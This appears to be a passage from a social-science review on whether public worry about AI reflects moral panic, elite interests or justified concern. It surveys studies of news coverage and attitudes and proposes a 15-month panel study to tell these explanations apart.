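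The most direct test for AI comes from the Netherlands. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news organisations published between January and October 2023. Software rated each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. Over the same months the researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, starting with 1,212 usable responses and ending with 750. They estimated what each person had read by adding up, across all the outlets,

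exposure = days a week the person reads the outlet × its number of ChatGPT articles × their tone

People who read more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. The statistical model predicted that 54 per cent of people with high exposure would hear of it between one survey and the next, compared with 45 per cent of people with low exposure. But exposure to negative, neutral or positive coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Coverage didn't become more negative, and people's views became very slightly more favourable. Dubèl and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of a moral panic.

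There was no panic, so the study can't show whether the press would cause one. It also began two months after ChatGPT's release, when 56 per cent of the panel had already heard of the chatbot, so it may have missed an early jump in worry. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom (2025)* reports that acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland between 2022 and 2023 and that more people wanted humans to keep control of decisions. It suggests that news coverage played a large part but does not test this.

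An American survey found a link between AI news and concern that the Dutch one did not. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2023 and found that 83 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would spread misinformation in the 2024 election. The odds of being concerned were 28 per cent higher for each step up a seven-step scale of how often people followed AI news. People who got AI news from television were also more concerned, mainly those aged 65 and over. Having used tools such as ChatGPT made no clear difference. This fits a panic that spreads through the news, but surveying people only once can't show whether news makes people worry or worried people look for news. The Dutch study is better evidence about cause because it followed the same people over time, but it measured general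 views of ChatGPT, not fear of election falsehoods.

Press coverage and public opinion can also move in opposite directions. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026) reports that public trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent in a year while press coverage became more sceptical. CARMA, which sells media analysis, took its articles from 45 markets but surveyed people in only 19 countries, so the comparison is rough.

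Media use may matter less than trust. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, based on a survey of 981 American adults, found that trust predicted people's opinions of AI better than media use, knowledge or ways of coping with a perceived threat. This fits all three explanations, because people may distrust AI companies for good reasons or bad ones.

Long records of public worry are scarce, and substitutes for them can mislead. *Coupled-NeuralHP (2026)* uses Google searches to measure the public's response to AI and checks them against Pew's surveys. Only three survey dates were available, and across them searches had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. Three pairs of random numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about six times in ten. Searches also measure attention rather than worry, because the total includes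 searches by students looking for help with essays as well as by frightened parents.

### What happens when people read about the dangers?

Experiments can show whether reading something changes people's views, because researchers decide at random who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI destroying humanity, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

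Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people's ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the larger follow-up didn't replicate this. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. These experiments provide better evidence than the polls do against Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. However, a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and the participants were not legislators.

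Longer texts can change views too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about AI's dangers. After reading it, people were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed, which may explain some of that change. Views on AI replacing human workers hardly changed, and the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

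The main experiment compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms, as "thinking" or "deciding", with versions that avoided such words. The wording made little or no difference. This counts against the idea that people fear AI because writers make it sound alive, though the experiment only tested the effect of a single sitting.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate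 and two lowered it. Newcomers would change their estimates most whether they were learning something or were easily swayed, so this pattern doesn't show which happened. The audience had also chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the researchers were the speaker and the moderator.

Messages about nearby harms seem to raise more concern than messages about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to look for messages that worry people. But Hoes and Gilardi also found that people took present harms more seriously, and neither result suggests that the public is fixated on a vague apocalypse.

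All of this shows that alarming material alarms people, as we would expect under either explanation. A more telling experiment would give people good evidence that a particular harm is smaller than they think. If their worry fell, that worry would be hard to call a panic. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about benefits don't provide this evidence, because AI can be useful and still do as much harm as people fear. An experiment should also compare how people respond to sound statistics and to a frightening anecdote, since people who respond equally to both aren't weighing the evidence.

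### Why the answer may stay unclear

Different explanations may be true of different people, or of different fears in the same person. An editor may worry about AI summaries because her newspaper is losing readers, and about fraud because criminals copied her father's voice. If researchers ask her only whether she is "concerned about AI", her answer will combine both worries. Averages over millions of people hide even more of these differences, so researchers have to ask about each fear separately.

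AI incidents are also hard to separate from news coverage of them. AllMind's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2022. But such counts rely largely on news reports, so they can rise because journalists have become more interested. A researcher who compared public worry with that count might therefore mistake a response to press coverage for a response to real harm.

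Prevention causes a deeper problem, because a harm that people prevented looks just like a false alarm. In simple terms,

harm that happens = harm that would have happened × (1 − share prevented)

Suppose a country records 100 cases of some AI fraud. If its precautions stopped 90 per cent of attempts, there would have been 1,000 cases without them, but if they did nothing, there would still have been 100. A level of alarm that looks excessive for 100 cases may be about right for 1,000, and the recorded total doesn't show which number is correct. For the same reason, nobody can say how far the technology companies' restrictions in 2024 explain why AI caused little disruption in that year's elections.

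Comparing places with and without a precaution can help tell the explanations apart. American states passed their laws on election deepfakes at different times, and a court struck down California's, so researchers could check whether deceptive fakes became more common where no law applied. Companies' safeguards also differ. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images, and nobody has documented anything similar from rivals with stricter filters. Grok's link to a large social network may explain part of the difference, but the episode gives some idea of what stricter filters prevent.

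None of these comparisons works for catastrophic AI risk, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that dismissed extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk", but that description fits any disaster that has never happened, including those that later do.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of low risk too. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, the chance of getting through four years without one would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, it would be 99.6 per cent. The four years since ChatGPT's release therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.5. This calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but people mostly fear systems more capable than those of the past four years. Researchers can still test whether people's fear of extinction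 responds to relevant evidence, such as whether companies manage to contain their models.

### A study that could separate them

One study could cover most of the table by following the same people for 15 months. It would need about 3,000 American adults from a panel chosen at random, 500 gatekeepers such as editors, election officials and public health spokespeople, and 500 professionals of similar age and education who have no say over what the public reads. The gatekeepers would be the hardest to recruit and would probably have to be reached through employers and professional associations. The public survey is clearly feasible, since Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of the same questions within six months, with about 1,300 adults in each. About half of the original Dutch panel had dropped out by its fifth round, so if the study started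 with 3,000 adults, only 1,500 might remain at the end.

The survey would run every three months from January 2027 to April 2028. Two extra rounds would be held in reserve, one for a serious incident that gets little coverage and one for a burst of coverage without a new incident, like the one after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Press attention and harm are easier to tell apart at such times than in ordinary months.

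The researchers would measure:

- **Worry**, with separate ratings for fraud, sexual deepfakes, false information, job losses and loss of control over AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation (2025)* has a ready-made scale of eight concrete worries, such as realistic fake photographs in an election.
- **Vagueness**, by asking about both a named risk and an everyday example of it, as *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education (2026)* did with students. A person who fears "AI fraud" but is untroubled by any actual case of it has a vague fear.
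- **Beliefs about size**, such as how many people in 1,000 lost money to AI fraud last year.
- **Remedies**, by asking people to choose between limits on what users may post and limits on what AI systems can do.
- **Coverage** of each harm in the outlets each person uses. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms (2025)* is a precedent for sorting AI news by type of harm.
- **Incidents**, from fraud complaints, reports to child-protection bodies, layoff notices and company disclosures, dated by when the harm happened and not by when the press found out.
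- **Standing**, such as changes in the audience, budget or staff of each gatekeeper's employer.

Researchers would have to fix their search terms before seeing any results, because otherwise they could choose terms that made news coverage appear to follow almost anything. *The As-If Machine (2026)* used Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, to count stories about science funding among eight million American articles. The exact phrase appeared in 493 stories, but adding a few related phrases raised the total to 6,579.

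For each fear, the main calculation would be

change in worry = a × change in coverage + b × change in incidents + c × loss of standing + error

Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of lasting traits, such as a nervous temperament. The numbers a, b and c measure how strongly worry changes with each cause when the other two stay the same.

The last round would include an experiment. The earlier answers about size would have shown which harms people overrate or underrate, so the researchers could use only true texts. One group would read sound evidence about an underrated harm, another sound evidence about an overrated one, a third a vivid story that gave no idea how common such cases were, and a control group something unrelated. Everyone would rate all the harms again right after reading and a month later. With about 375 people in each group, the study could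 detect a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

Moral panic would be a weak explanation if a was close to zero while b was clearly positive, and if people worried less after reading that a harm was smaller than they had thought. It would be especially weak if worry did not change after a burst of empty coverage but rose after a little-noticed wave of fraud.

The elite explanation would fail if gatekeepers were no more worried about false information than other professionals, and editors at shrinking newspapers were about as worried as editors at growing ones. It would also count against the explanation if the general public were as worried as gatekeepers, unless the public's worry rose only after gatekeepers had warned of the problem.

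The justified-concern explanation would lose support if b were close to zero, the vivid story raised worry more than the sound evidence did, and the most worried people greatly overestimated well-documented harms and stayed just as worried after seeing the real figures. The researchers would have to judge each fear separately and allow for any harm that precautions had prevented.
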